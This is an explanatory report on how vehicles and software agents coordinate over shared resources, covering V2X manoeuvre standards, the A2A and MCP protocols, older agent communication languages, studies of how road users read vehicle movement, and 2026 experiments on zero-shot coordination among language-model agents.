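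B detects the conflict with its own plan and looks for a way to fulfil the request, such as backing into a driveway. If the inconvenience is acceptable, B broadcasts the reversing path as its new reference trajectory. In the basic method B sends no other acceptance, so A has to infer the agreement by comparing B's new plan with the old one. The agreement is therefore implicit even though the message format is explicit. An extended version adds codes for offering, accepting and declining. Once B has agreed, A adopts the requested path as its own reference trajectory, and each car checks with its sensors that the other is following its announced path.

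This would settle the encounter if one car asks and the other is willing. If both ask, they need to know which has precedence. The car with lower precedence must change its plan, while the other may choose whether to help. Under ETSI's approach, local traffic rules determine precedence. A common rule makes drivers wait when the obstruction is on their side, but here parked cars stand on both sides, so that rule doesn't determine which car should wait.

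When two cars have an equal right to move into the same lane, ETSI gives the space to whichever sends its intent first. The same rule could work on the narrow street, unless both cars transmit before either has received the other's message. If a conflict persists, all the vehicles involved use a fallback, typically slowing down. Slowing down is sensible on a motorway, but two cars that have already stopped would stay where they are.

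The extended version could offer another way to choose which car reverses, because it attaches a cost to each trajectory. Costs run from −1, for the best path a car could have with everyone's help, to 1, for the greatest effort it would make for somebody else. The car that could reverse at lower cost might then give way. But ETSI expects manufacturers to calculate costs by different formulas, so a cost of 0.4 may not mean the same thing for two makes of car. A manufacturer would also gain by overstating its cars' costs, the same weakness as in the "urgency" field discussed under cheap talk.

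Promises are also weak in the proposal. One draft format in the study has codes for an offer, an acceptance and a refusal, but none for withdrawing an acceptance. A car that withdraws broadcasts a new reference trajectory, and the other car has to detect the change, perhaps when it is already in the gap. Privacy rules add to the difficulty, because if B's temporary ID changes halfway through the manoeuvre, A may no longer recognise the car that agreed to reverse. ETSI therefore suggests special handling of ID changes during joint manoeuvres.

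SAE's standard describes the disputed space more directly. According to ETSI's summary, a J3186 manoeuvre specifies the vehicle carrying it out, the vehicles it affects, its timing and a "target road resource". The resource can be a box at a fixed position, a box defined by the vehicles around it, or an area along a trajectory. Car A could describe the gap as a box to occupy for the next 12 seconds, without working out a path for B.

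Errors could still occur even if vehicles agreed on a format. ETSI warns that an inaccurate position could show the sender in the wrong lane, and asks how to ensure that two vehicles that support the same manoeuvre carry it out the same way.

### One task through A2A

The A2A protocol was built from the start for requests between software agents. One agent, the client, asks another, the server, to do a piece of work. The current version is 1.0. According to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released*, the project's Java software matched the final text by April 2026.

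In the shared sorting call example, suppose the second coding agent, which has to add descending order, asks the first to make both changes.

The second agent begins by fetching the first agent's "agent card", a file at a standard web address. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to list the agent's name, its skills, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the addresses and protocol versions it supports. The card can also describe how to log in. The second agent finds a skill such as "edits code in this project" and sends a message with the request. A message has an ID, a role (either "user" or "agent") and one or more parts, which can be text, files, links or structured data.

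The first agent may reply with a plain message or create a task with an ID that both sides use. The task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". If the first agent needs the second to specify the default order, it sets the task to "input required", and the second agent replies under the same task ID. The task then becomes "completed", with the combined edit to the sorting call attached as an artifact. It could instead end as "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected".

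This avoids the conflict because one agent hands its work to the other. A2A helps less if both agents want to keep their own work. They can discuss the file in free text, but the protocol has no field for claiming it and no state that requires the other agent to leave it alone. A third agent that edits the file would not know about the conversation.

The states don't bind anyone either. An agent can reject a task it has already started if it decides it can't or won't continue, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes the same rule in Google's own service. The client can ask to cancel a task, but A2A doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. The client also can't inspect the other agent's plan to see whether it is likely to finish. A2A assumes that the other agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan are hidden, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry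 body.

Two agents could even deadlock through A2A. By default, a client that has started a task waits until the task ends or needs input. If the coding agents ask each other at the same moment to make the combined edit, and each can handle only one job at a time, each will wait for the other. A client can avoid this by asking for an immediate reply and checking on the task later, but A2A does not specify which agent should then do the work.

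Version 1.0 mainly made the protocol more precise. A card can now list several addresses, each with its own protocol version, and *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* describes a method for verifying signatures on cards. An agent that does not support the client's version must return an error, which is safer than misreading the request when developers upgrade at different times.

### One tool call through MCP

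An MCP tool may be a database, a search engine or a program that edits files, and it runs on a server. The agent's side of the connection is the client.

In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call begins when the client requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts, usually with a description in ordinary language. The model chooses a tool, the client sends the name and inputs, and the server returns a result or an error. If the server needs more information, such as a confirmation from the user, it returns a list of questions. The client then repeats the call with the answers.

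A server can coordinate several agents even though nothing in this exchange refers to a second one. Suppose the project's server offers a hypothetical tool called "claim file". The first coding agent calls it and receives a code that it must include whenever it changes the file. The second agent calls the same tool and receives the error "file in use until 3 pm". The server acts as the traffic light, and it breaks ties by granting the claim it processes first.

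The claim works only because the server's developer built it. Under MCP, the code is ordinary text that the model passes from one call to the next. Another project's server might call its tool "lock", let claims last for a day, or have no such tool. An agent that can edit the file in some other way never encounters the claim.

The version of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the optional sessions that let a server remember who was calling, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). Every request now carries its own version and capability information, and a server that needs to connect one call with the next must issue a code like the one above. Any copy of a server can now answer any request without shared storage, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). File claims are an exception, because two copies that kept separate records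 could grant the same file to two agents.

The new version also dropped a way to resume a broken reply, so if the connection fails, the client has to send the call again as a new request. If the server grants the claim but the reply is lost, the response to the second request may show only that the file is in use, not that the agent itself holds the claim. This is a small version of the two generals' problem. The server could avoid it by recognising the repeated request, and an expiry time would limit how long the file stays blocked. The specification recommends that servers state the lifetime of such codes in the tool's description, where the model can read it.

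### Where each standard stops

| | Claim a shared resource | State an intention | Make and withdraw a commitment | Break a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic safety message** | No | Only through gear, indicators or predicted curve | No | No |
| **Signal priority request** | Yes, from the junction's controller | Yes, the intended route through the junction | The controller grants; the vehicle can cancel its request | The controller decides |
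| **ETSI's proposal** | Yes, as a requested trajectory | Yes, as a reference trajectory | By a code or a changed trajectory; withdrawal by changing it again | Traffic rules, or the first to send |
| **A2A 1.0** | Only in free text | Only in free text | An agent can take on a task and later reject it | No |
| **MCP, July 2026** | Only through a tool that the server offers | Only through such a tool | Only through such a tool | The server decides, if it has a rule |

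Apart from ETSI's first-sender rule, every tie-breaking method in these standards depends on something outside the two agents, such as a controller, a server or a traffic law. A2A has no way to break a tie, although it is the only one of these software protocols where agents from different developers address each other directly. Developers could add claims and commitments through its extensions, which an agent lists on its card and can mark as required. An extension for claiming files would help only if both developers adopted it.

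### Older languages with typed messages

Researchers had already designed messages for some of these purposes in the 1990s. They drew on the speech act theory of J. L. Austin and John Searle, which treats promising, requesting and informing as different acts people perform with words. They reasoned that a machine could handle a message more easily if the sender labelled it with the act it performed.

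*KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Tim Finin and colleagues, 1994) describes the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which put this into practice. A KQML message starts with a type, such as "tell", "ask-if" or "achieve". Other fields identify the sender, the receiver, the language of the content, and the ontology, or vocabulary, that defines its terms. Agents called facilitators helped other agents find partners, much as agent cards do today.

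KQML's early descriptions defined its message types loosely, and separate projects developed incompatible dialects. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque complained in *Communicative Actions for Artificial Agents* (1995) that it also lacked the class of speech acts that commit the speaker to doing something. A car could use KQML to tell another car where it was or ask it to reverse, but had no standard message type for promising to wait.

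The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards group founded in 1996, tried to fix both faults in its Agent Communication Language (ACL). The final version has 22 message types. Besides "inform" and "request", they include "propose", "accept-proposal", "agree", "refuse" and "cancel". FIPA also published standard sequences of messages. In one, an agent calls for proposals, others make offers before a deadline, and the first agent accepts one and rejects the rest.

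On the narrow street, car A could propose to back into the driveway if B then drove through, and B could accept. In the shared project, one coding agent could request that the other leave the sorting call alone, and the other could agree or refuse. A simple program could tell these replies apart by their types, without interpreting free text. A2A messages have no such types. Their role field shows only which side is speaking, so the receiving model has to work out from the text whether a sentence is a promise, a suggestion or a report. Language models are good at this, but two models may disagree about whether a sentence states a plan or makes a promise.

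FIPA's language does not resolve every tie. Both cars could call for proposals at the same time, and someone would still have to decide which call counted.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

FIPA defined its message types by what the sender believes and intends. When agent i informs agent j of a statement φ, the definition has two parts:

Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

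Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. So i may send "inform" only if it believes φ and does not believe that j already has a view about φ. The message is meant to make j believe φ.

Under these definitions, FIPA's "agree" message type is a special case of "inform". An agent that agrees to do something informs the other that it intends to do it. If car A agrees to wait and then drives into the gap, it may still have followed the rules, provided it intended to wait when it sent the message.

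Munindar Singh objected to this approach in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). He argued that a standard for agents from different developers should let someone test whether an agent complies, and that no outsider can read the beliefs of another company's agent. Michael Wooldridge stated the problem more precisely in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998). A tester would need the agent's program and an agreed way to translate the program's states into beliefs and intentions, and for most programs nobody has such a translation. The objection applies fully to A2A, whose designers chose to keep each agent's internal state hidden.

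Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. In the notation he and others developed, C(A, B, p, q) means A is committed to B to bring about q if p happens. On the narrow street, p could be "B enters the gap within ten seconds" and q "A stays in the driveway until B has passed". The message "agree" creates this commitment whatever A believes. If B enters in time, A's commitment becomes unconditional. A fulfils it by staying put and violates it by pulling out early, and B can release A at any point. A may also cancel if the rules allow it, for example by giving notice before B starts to move. Anyone with a record of the messages and the cars' movements can check whether A kept its commitment.

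The older definitions, based on beliefs and intended effects, help an agent plan what to say because they connect each message type with a reason for sending it. A list of public commitments shows what an agent owes, but not why it should have made the promise. The two approaches could work together if the published standard covered only what others can observe and each developer remained free to use beliefs inside its own agent.

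Public commitments also need a shared record. If B's acceptance message is lost, B may record a commitment that A does not, so the protocol needs a rule for when a message takes effect.

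## Studies of how drivers and pedestrians read a vehicle's movement

People on the road settle most conflicts over space within seconds, without typed messages or a shared record of commitments. Researchers have filmed these encounters and tested in simulators which parts of a vehicle's movement other people rely on.

### What people do at the roadside

For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) watched pedestrians cross in front of approaching vehicles at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. In 701 cases, a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the shared space at about the same time. No driver sounded the horn, and two flashed their headlights. About 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, although the observers had data on drivers' hands for only 475 cases. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, and 89% looked towards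 the approaching vehicle.

The observers stopped recording eye contact after trial runs because they could not establish it with certainty. Instead, the team questioned 144 pedestrians right after they crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they used no information from the driver, and 27% of pedestrians said they used eye contact to show that they meant to cross.

These roads mostly had a 50 km/h limit, and Lee and colleagues suggest that gestures may be more common in deadlocks and at short distances, both of which occur on narrow streets. But *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario*, which analysed film of 100 encounters at a two-sided bottleneck in Braunschweig, Germany, found that gestures played only a minor part there too. Braking was the most common first change in behaviour, and it usually came from the driver who then went second. Drivers who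 went second also stopped or moved to the side of the road more often, while those who went first accelerated more and moved towards the centre. The researchers found no informal rule linking the order of arrival to the order of passing, so a robotaxi programmed to expect drivers to pass in the order they arrived would often be wrong.

Movement can reveal a driver's decision fairly early. *Analysis of Implicit Communication of Motorists and Cyclists in Intersection* (2022), a study from the German Aerospace Center, measured 206 close encounters between cars turning right and cyclists riding straight on. Both had a green light, and the cyclists had priority. The cyclist went first in 177 cases, and in the other 29 (14%) the driver forced a way through. For each point on the approach, the researchers calculated who would arrive first, and by how much, if both kept their speed and path. Before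 the stop line, the car was generally on course to arrive first. Drivers who would yield began to lose that lead at the stop line or about 20 metres before the paths crossed, whereas those who pushed through almost always stayed more than a second ahead. These are averages, so a single car may be harder to judge. The video was too coarse to show a wave, so the results cannot be used to confirm that gestures are rare.

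### Moving sideways

The sideways movements filmed in Braunschweig also work when a computer makes them. For the 2025 dissertation *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, Li gave 40 drivers with British licences 32 encounters each at a simulated bottleneck. Both cars started 50 metres from the gap at 15 miles per hour. In half the encounters the oncoming car yielded, braking from 30 metres before the gap and stopping 10 metres short of it. In some of these it also pulled a metre away from the centre line. In the other half it kept its speed and drove through, sometimes after moving 0.6 metres towards the centre.

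Sideways movement influenced the drivers more than anything else Li varied. When the yielding car pulled aside, drivers went first more often, decided sooner and gave higher ratings for safety, comprehension and trust. When the car did not yield, drivers said they understood it better if it moved towards the centre, but they gave way more often and decided faster without that movement. A designer who relied on the ratings alone might choose the less effective movement.

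The experiment could not produce a lasting standoff because the yielding car drove through the gap if the participant had not moved within five seconds.

Pedestrians seem to read sideways movement similarly. In *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021) showed 1,104 people online 28 animated clips of an approaching automated car, each clip twice. Viewers held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. Moving towards the pedestrian to yield, and away to continue, worked better than the reverse. For a pedestrian at the near kerb, this matches Li's experiment, because in both cases a car that gives way moves towards the edge of the road. That movement brings the car closer to the pedestrian but takes it away from the oncoming driver's path, so software that treated all movement towards the other party as a threat would be right for the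 driver but wrong for the pedestrian.

### Braking with more than one meaning

Cars brake for many reasons, so slowing down alone can leave people unsure. For *Effects of Non-Verbal Communication Cues on Decisions and Confidence of Drivers*, Kitazaki and Myhre interviewed 65 people in Iowa City about animated encounters at a junction without signs. When a car on the crossing road slowed down, participants said they would yield less often, but they remained unsure what its driver intended. Their confidence rose when the experimenter added a wave meaning "go ahead".

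About 87% of participants knew that traffic law gave priority to the car on the right when two paths crossed. Their answers hardly depended on which car was on the right, however, so knowing a rule is evidently not enough to make it a convention.

Turning cars pose a particular problem because they have to slow down whether or not they will yield. Harkin's *Interaction at Intersections* studied them in two video-based laboratory experiments and one field study. The field study used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly drives a car that appears to drive itself. Pedestrians and cyclists felt safer and behaved more confidently when the car braked early and continuously, and they became cautious when it moved more abruptly.

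A car can also influence people without giving way. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (2024), Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues had 19 drivers in a simulator decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming automated car that had priority. The car sometimes braked or accelerated briefly, then returned to its original speed. Braking affected the drivers' decisions, but accelerating did not. In the Iowa interviews, however, speeding up made people more confident about the other driver's intention when the two paths crossed. The results may differ because the interviewer described the acceleration beforehand, whereas drivers in the simulator had to notice it.

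In the model that best explained the simulator results, the driver repeatedly estimates the approaching car's distance and arrival time, with some error each time, and decides once the accumulated evidence reaches a fixed threshold. The process starts with a bias towards going. A driver could therefore decide to go during a brief slowdown and begin to turn just as the car sped up again. If the car had braked for a pothole, it would have sent a signal its designers did not intend.

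### Where external displays help

Many researchers have tried to remove this uncertainty with light bands, screens or projections on the outside of the car. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications on such displays and found researchers still divided on whether cars need them. They agree more widely that a display should show what the car is doing or intends to do, and should not tell people to cross, because several people may see it at once.

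A display ought to be most useful in a deadlock. *Investigating the Effects of External Communication and Automation Behavior on Manual Drivers* (Colley, Fabian and Rukzio, 2022) simulated a deadlock in virtual reality, with three cars all turning left at a four-way junction without signs or lights. Under German law, a driver must wait for a car from the right and, when turning left, for oncoming traffic, so each car had to wait for another. The oncoming car, which was automated, then either went first or yielded. In half of the trials, it signalled which it would do with red or green arrows on its front and on the road.

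The 17 participants spent an average of 7.9 seconds in the junction with the display and 10.6 seconds without it. Times without the display had a standard deviation of 18 seconds, so a few very long waits may account for much of the difference. All three crashes happened without the display, when the automated car went first. Participants felt safer with the display but rated the car as less polite.

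A later virtual-reality experiment, *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects on behaviour. Its 40 participants each took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver. An automated car always yielded to them, with or without a cyan light band that pulsed to show it was giving way. Nobody told them what the light meant. In every role, they felt safer with the light, trusted the car more and found the task less demanding. Average perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose from 0.64 without the light to 1.62 with it.

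| Role | Seconds before entering the road or junction, without light band | With light band |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver** | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| **Cyclist** | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| **Pedestrian** | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The drivers, who faced much the same three-way deadlock as in the 2022 experiment, gained about a second, while the cyclists lost more than a second. In two of the three traffic conditions, the cyclists looked at the car more when it had the light band, so the light may have held their attention without helping them decide. Pedestrians watched the car stop and crossed when they were ready, whatever its lights did, so a display can evidently reassure people without making them move sooner.

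In Li's experiment, drivers went first more often when the yielding car had a light band, whether or not the car also pulled aside. The light improved their understanding when the car braked in a straight line, but not when it braked and pulled aside. In the latter case, some participants said the light made them less certain. Li notes that an earlier simulator study had found a benefit in both cases.

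Simulator studies may overstate the benefits of external displays. Tran and colleagues report that virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while physical prototypes and Wizard of Oz tests give more mixed results. Only ten of the 620 publications concerned deployed vehicles or on-road testing. One encouraging field result comes from *A Real Bottleneck Scenario* (Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues, 2023), which used a Wizard of Oz car with an external display. Cues about acceleration and deceleration changed which drivers took priority, in line with related simulator studies.

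Companies differ in how much they rely on displays or movement to signal what a car is doing. Waymo's roof display was introduced in 2020 to help riders find their car, and by 2023 it also warned about pedestrians crossing and doors opening. Tran and colleagues found that Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on movement. If one company's cars signal that they are yielding with a light and another's signal it only by braking, people may start to wonder what it means when the light is off.

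### When a display and a movement disagree

The displays in all three simulator experiments matched what the car then did, but people could still find them contradictory. In the 2022 junction experiment, the automated car signalled a left turn while its display showed that it would yield. Both signals were accurate, since the car would turn left after the participant had gone, but participants found the combination confusing. Some also could not tell whether a red arrow meant that they should stop or that the car was stopping.

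The same participants also encountered a more unusual manoeuvre at a junction with traffic lights. An automated car received a V2X message that a fire engine was approaching from a side street. It then either pulled onto the kerb or drove into the junction to block it, displaying the words "Nearing fire truck" with moving arrows both times. Each of the 17 drivers saw both versions. There were no crashes when the car pulled over and six when it blocked the junction, although Colley and colleagues had expected blocking to improve safety. The message was accurate, but it did not make the unfamiliar movement understandable in the few seconds drivers had.

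Some signals have no obvious meaning. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated the same pulsing light and fast sound as the best way to communicate both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". Two manufacturers could use that signal to mean opposite things, as in Lewis's signalling game.

People are also wary when a signal conflicts with a traffic rule they rely on. In the Iowa interviews, subjects turning left knew that oncoming traffic had priority. They said they would yield less often if the oncoming driver slowed down and waved them through, but their confidence fell. Tran and colleagues count only 14 publications on similar problems with displays, such as malfunctions, misleading signals and excessive trust.

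### Do people exploit cautious vehicles?

Some evidence suggests that people will push in front of a machine that always yields, but it comes mostly from what people say they would do. Li cites a 2020 questionnaire in which participants said they would act more aggressively towards automated cars than towards human drivers, and several later studies that found human drivers less willing to yield to automated cars. But she also cites a 2019 Wizard of Oz study in which pedestrians took about as long to decide in front of a seemingly driverless car as in front of an ordinary one.

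Before each encounter, Li told drivers in a message whether a computer or a person controlled the oncoming car. The same software controlled it every time, but on the "human" trials an experimenter behind a curtain worked a set of pedals so that drivers would hear pedal sounds. The label made no difference to what drivers did or how they felt.

This is good evidence that the label "automated" does not by itself lead people to bully a car, but weaker evidence about how they would treat a car that really is more cautious. The simulated car behaved the same under either label, failing to yield in half of the encounters, so participants had no extra caution to discover or exploit. In Harkin's field study, pedestrians and cyclists paid more attention to the seemingly automated car, which points away from exploitation, but they were new to it. People who pass the same robotaxis every day have time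 to learn how much they can get away with, and short experiments cannot measure that.

Regulation may make such learning easier. Tran and colleagues found that the few national rules written for automated vehicles' external signals focus on showing that the car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz already has approval for turquoise lights that do this. A car with such lights would lose the protection that Millard-Ball saw in looking like an ordinary car. A General Motors patent describes a vehicle that responds to hostile road users first with warnings and then, depending on the risk, by driving another way or notifying the authorities.

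### Do signals carry across countries?

Drivers and pedestrians rely on movement fairly consistently, at least within Europe. Gestures, horns and lights were rare in all three cities that Lee and colleagues visited. Pulling towards the edge of the road signalled yielding both to the drivers filmed in Germany, who keep right, and to those in the British simulator, who keep left. The meaning seems to depend on whether the vehicle moves towards or away from the centre line, so a company could mirror the movement for a country that drives on the other side.

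People vary more in how they respond to this information. At the Athens junction, 84% of pedestrians kept their pace while crossing, compared with 41% in Leeds and 21% in Munich. Nationality may not explain the gap, because most pedestrians in Leeds were young adults near a university, while those in Athens were older and in the city centre. Whatever the cause, if a car treated a steady pace as a sign that a pedestrian had not noticed it, the car would brake needlessly more often in Athens than in Leeds or Munich.

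Explicit signals depend more on local knowledge, because people must understand the language of any words used and must have already learned what the light patterns mean. Only ten of the publications in Tran and colleagues' review focused on culture.

### What a message adds when a machine is reading

Every reader in the experiments above was a person, so the results are a poor guide to how one company's car would interpret another's.

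In Mahajan and Zhang's *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023), the reader is an automated car rather than a person. In their simulation, this car joins a motorway from a slip road while another automated car approaches in the nearest lane, among four simulated human drivers. The motorway car plans to keep its speed, change lane, speed up or slow down. It can send its plan as five bits, each showing whether it may take a particular action. The merging car learns by trial and error, earning points for a quick and safe merge and losing five points for a crash. They trained it five times with the message and five times without. The motorway car followed its plan whether or not it sent the message, so only the message differed.

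| Motorway car's plan | Average score with message | Average score without | Training runs that still led to crashes, with message | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep its speed** | 2.73 | 1.42 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **Slow down at 160 m** | 2.96 | 1.49 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **Slow down at 190 m** | 2.90 | 1.44 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **Slow down at 220 m** | 2.74 | −0.12 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The distances mark where the motorway car began to slow, and merging became possible at 230 metres. The message raised the score for the other two plans by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and there were no crashes with or without it.

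The message helped because the motorway car drove at the same steady speed under all four plans until it began its manoeuvre, so its movement could not show which plan it was following. Without the message, the merging car learned one cautious habit of lining up behind the other car, which worked badly if that car then slowed down. With the message, it could prepare to merge in front. The message helped most when the slowdown came latest and left the least time to react.

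The crash figures are rough because each condition had only five runs, and the scores without the message varied widely. The comparison probably also understates what movement can convey, because the merging car received only each vehicle's current position and speed. Without earlier readings, it could not directly detect that another car had started to brake.

The motorway car always did what it had announced and never adjusted to the merging car. The two cars also did not have to coordinate at first meeting, because the merging car had learned what the five digits meant during 40,000 steps of practice with this one partner. A car from another developer would have needed the format in advance.

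## Experiments with language-model agents that cannot exchange messages

Agents from different developers often have to coordinate the first time they meet, without having practised together. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination.

Language models might be good at coordinating without messages. They have learned from much of the same text, so two of them could treat the same option as the obvious choice even if their developers had no contact. In 2026, several research teams tested this by giving agents a joint task and no way to discuss it.

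### Practising with a copy

Developers often train or test an agent in self-play, which pairs it with a copy of itself. Cross-play pairs it with an independently made partner. An agent can do perfectly in self-play and badly in cross-play, as with the two companies' headlight codes.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who both choose a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine and average 0.11 points, whereas they score 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Agents trained in self-play settled on one of the 1-point levers, scored 1 in training, and then failed to match partners trained separately.

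The remedy, other-play, changes what the agent practises against. In each round of training, the software randomly relabels everything that could be swapped without changing the task. The agent then learns to maximise

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here J is the joint score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, φ is a random relabelling, and E_φ is the average over all relabellings. A habit such as "pull the third lever" scores poorly because the partner's third lever is usually a different one. On a perfectly symmetrical narrow street, north and south can also be relabelled, so other-play would rule out "northbound goes first" and leave something like random waiting.

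Other-play still requires developers to agree, but only on a training method, not on what to do in each situation the agents might meet. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can produce several equally good solutions that do not work together, and that it does not choose between them consistently. A tie-breaking rule fixes this, but zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

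### The Cat and Dog game

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford ran a broad test of language models on such problems. They used small games that each isolate one difficulty, and studied one called Cat and Dog most closely.

Alice and Bob play a game with a shared score. Alice can see either a cat or a dog, but a wall blocks Bob's view. She can remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. She can also turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which changes the score. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5.

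Removing the wall lets Bob guess correctly, so it yields 10 − 5 = 5. The light could yield the full 10, but only if both players use the same code, and "on means cat" works exactly as well as "on means dog". If Bob acts on the light, and p is the probability that he reads it as Alice intended, signalling earns on average:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 75%. For strangers with no reason to prefer either code, p is 50%, and signalling has an average payoff of zero. Bob does better to guess whenever p is above 52.5%, because his alternative has a payoff of only 0.5. He may therefore act on a signal that a careful Alice would never have sent.

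Hayler and colleagues explained cross-play to the agents and asked them to aim for a high cross-play score. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It still turned on the light to avoid losing 5 points, matching the light with the first animal, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "light on = dog" as the natural convention because a light can be a warning, and it did not consider declining to guess.

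The team also tested each model 100 times in the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which are far weaker at mathematics and programming than the leading models, followed the strategy calculated to be best. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess from the light alone.

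### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Stronger models might find the safe choice more often than smaller ones, so Hayler and colleagues tested three newer models as Alice and varied how much each could reason before answering.

| Model | Removed the wall, low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 26% | 46% | 49% |

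More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which removed the wall much less often than OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 (about 75% of the time). Among smaller models, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a shared convention that did not exist. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend, given the margin of error.

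Google's models changed in the other direction. Gemini 3 Pro had consistently used the light to mean "cat". Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Alice, earned exactly 5 in all 20 of its games with four partners, which is the score it would get by removing the wall every time. A partner therefore cannot count on a model's habits lasting from one release to the next.

### The narrow tunnel

Hayler and colleagues built another game to imitate two Waymo cars filmed trying to yield to each other at a narrow passage. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five spaces and must swap places. The middle space holds only one of them. On each turn, both agents simultaneously choose to move left, move right or stay. If both try to enter the middle space, neither moves. Each turn takes one point off the score, and a score of −20 or worse counts as a failure.

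For this test, five models wrote programs that could play either side: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The failure rate was 7% when one program controlled both agents and 17% when programs from two different models controlled one agent each.

For example, in one pair of programs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule that the agent heading right should wait, and GPT-5.2 wrote a rule that the agent heading right should go first. Each model presented its rule as one that an independent programmer would also arrive at. If Claude's program heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait. If they swap ends, both try to enter the middle space and block each other. Either way, they deadlock unless one of them has a fallback.

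Two programs written separately by the same model could also clash. Claude's programs failed in two of three pairings, whereas those from GPT-5.2, Grok and Gemini never failed. Three pairings per model is a very small sample, but it is enough to show that such clashes can happen.

Agents that chose each move as they went, and so could react to a blocked move, did better than programs written in advance. Grok 4.1 Fast got through the tunnel with a copy of itself in all 50 attempts, and GPT-5.2 failed only once. However, GPT-5.2 lost an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5 for the best programs. Nobody has yet reported how such agents manage the tunnel with a partner from another developer.

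### A written rule against arbitrary choices

Other-play requires developers to agree on a training method. Language models follow written instructions, so Hayler and colleagues propose that developers instead agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Their handwritten version instructs the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and to check whether a different but equivalent signalling code would work as well and whether the two players' roles could be swapped.

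The definition worked almost perfectly in Cat and Dog. Grok 4.1 Fast, playing with a copy of itself, improved from an average score of −0.75 to a score of 5 in every game. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 also scored 5 in every game and in every pairing, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the agents examples of good coordination from other games did not have this effect. In the tunnel, the definition reduced failures between different models' programs from 17% to 11%.

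The definition also made agents too cautious. One game repeats the signalling problem for ten rounds, which gives the players time to establish a code. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83, though GPT-5.2 failed in 16% of games. With the definition, both revealed the answer every round and scored exactly 50.

In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, and they lose 1,000 points if it does. The definition raised Grok's average score from −150 to −16, but its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because agents now waited for each other at the edge. For two cars, this would be a good trade-off, since a standoff is much better than a collision, but someone would still have to resolve the standoff.

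The team then had a language model rewrite the definition repeatedly and kept the versions that scored best. This produced a single sentence advising agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results further, but the gains in coordination between different models were modest. Either text is a convention that developers would have to adopt, much like a protocol, though one paragraph might cover tasks nobody had foreseen.

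### Options that stand out

Nothing distinguishes the two codes in Cat and Dog, but many real choices have a focal point, an option that stands out to all parties, so they can choose it without talking. For example, people asked to name the same number as each other between 1 and 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100.

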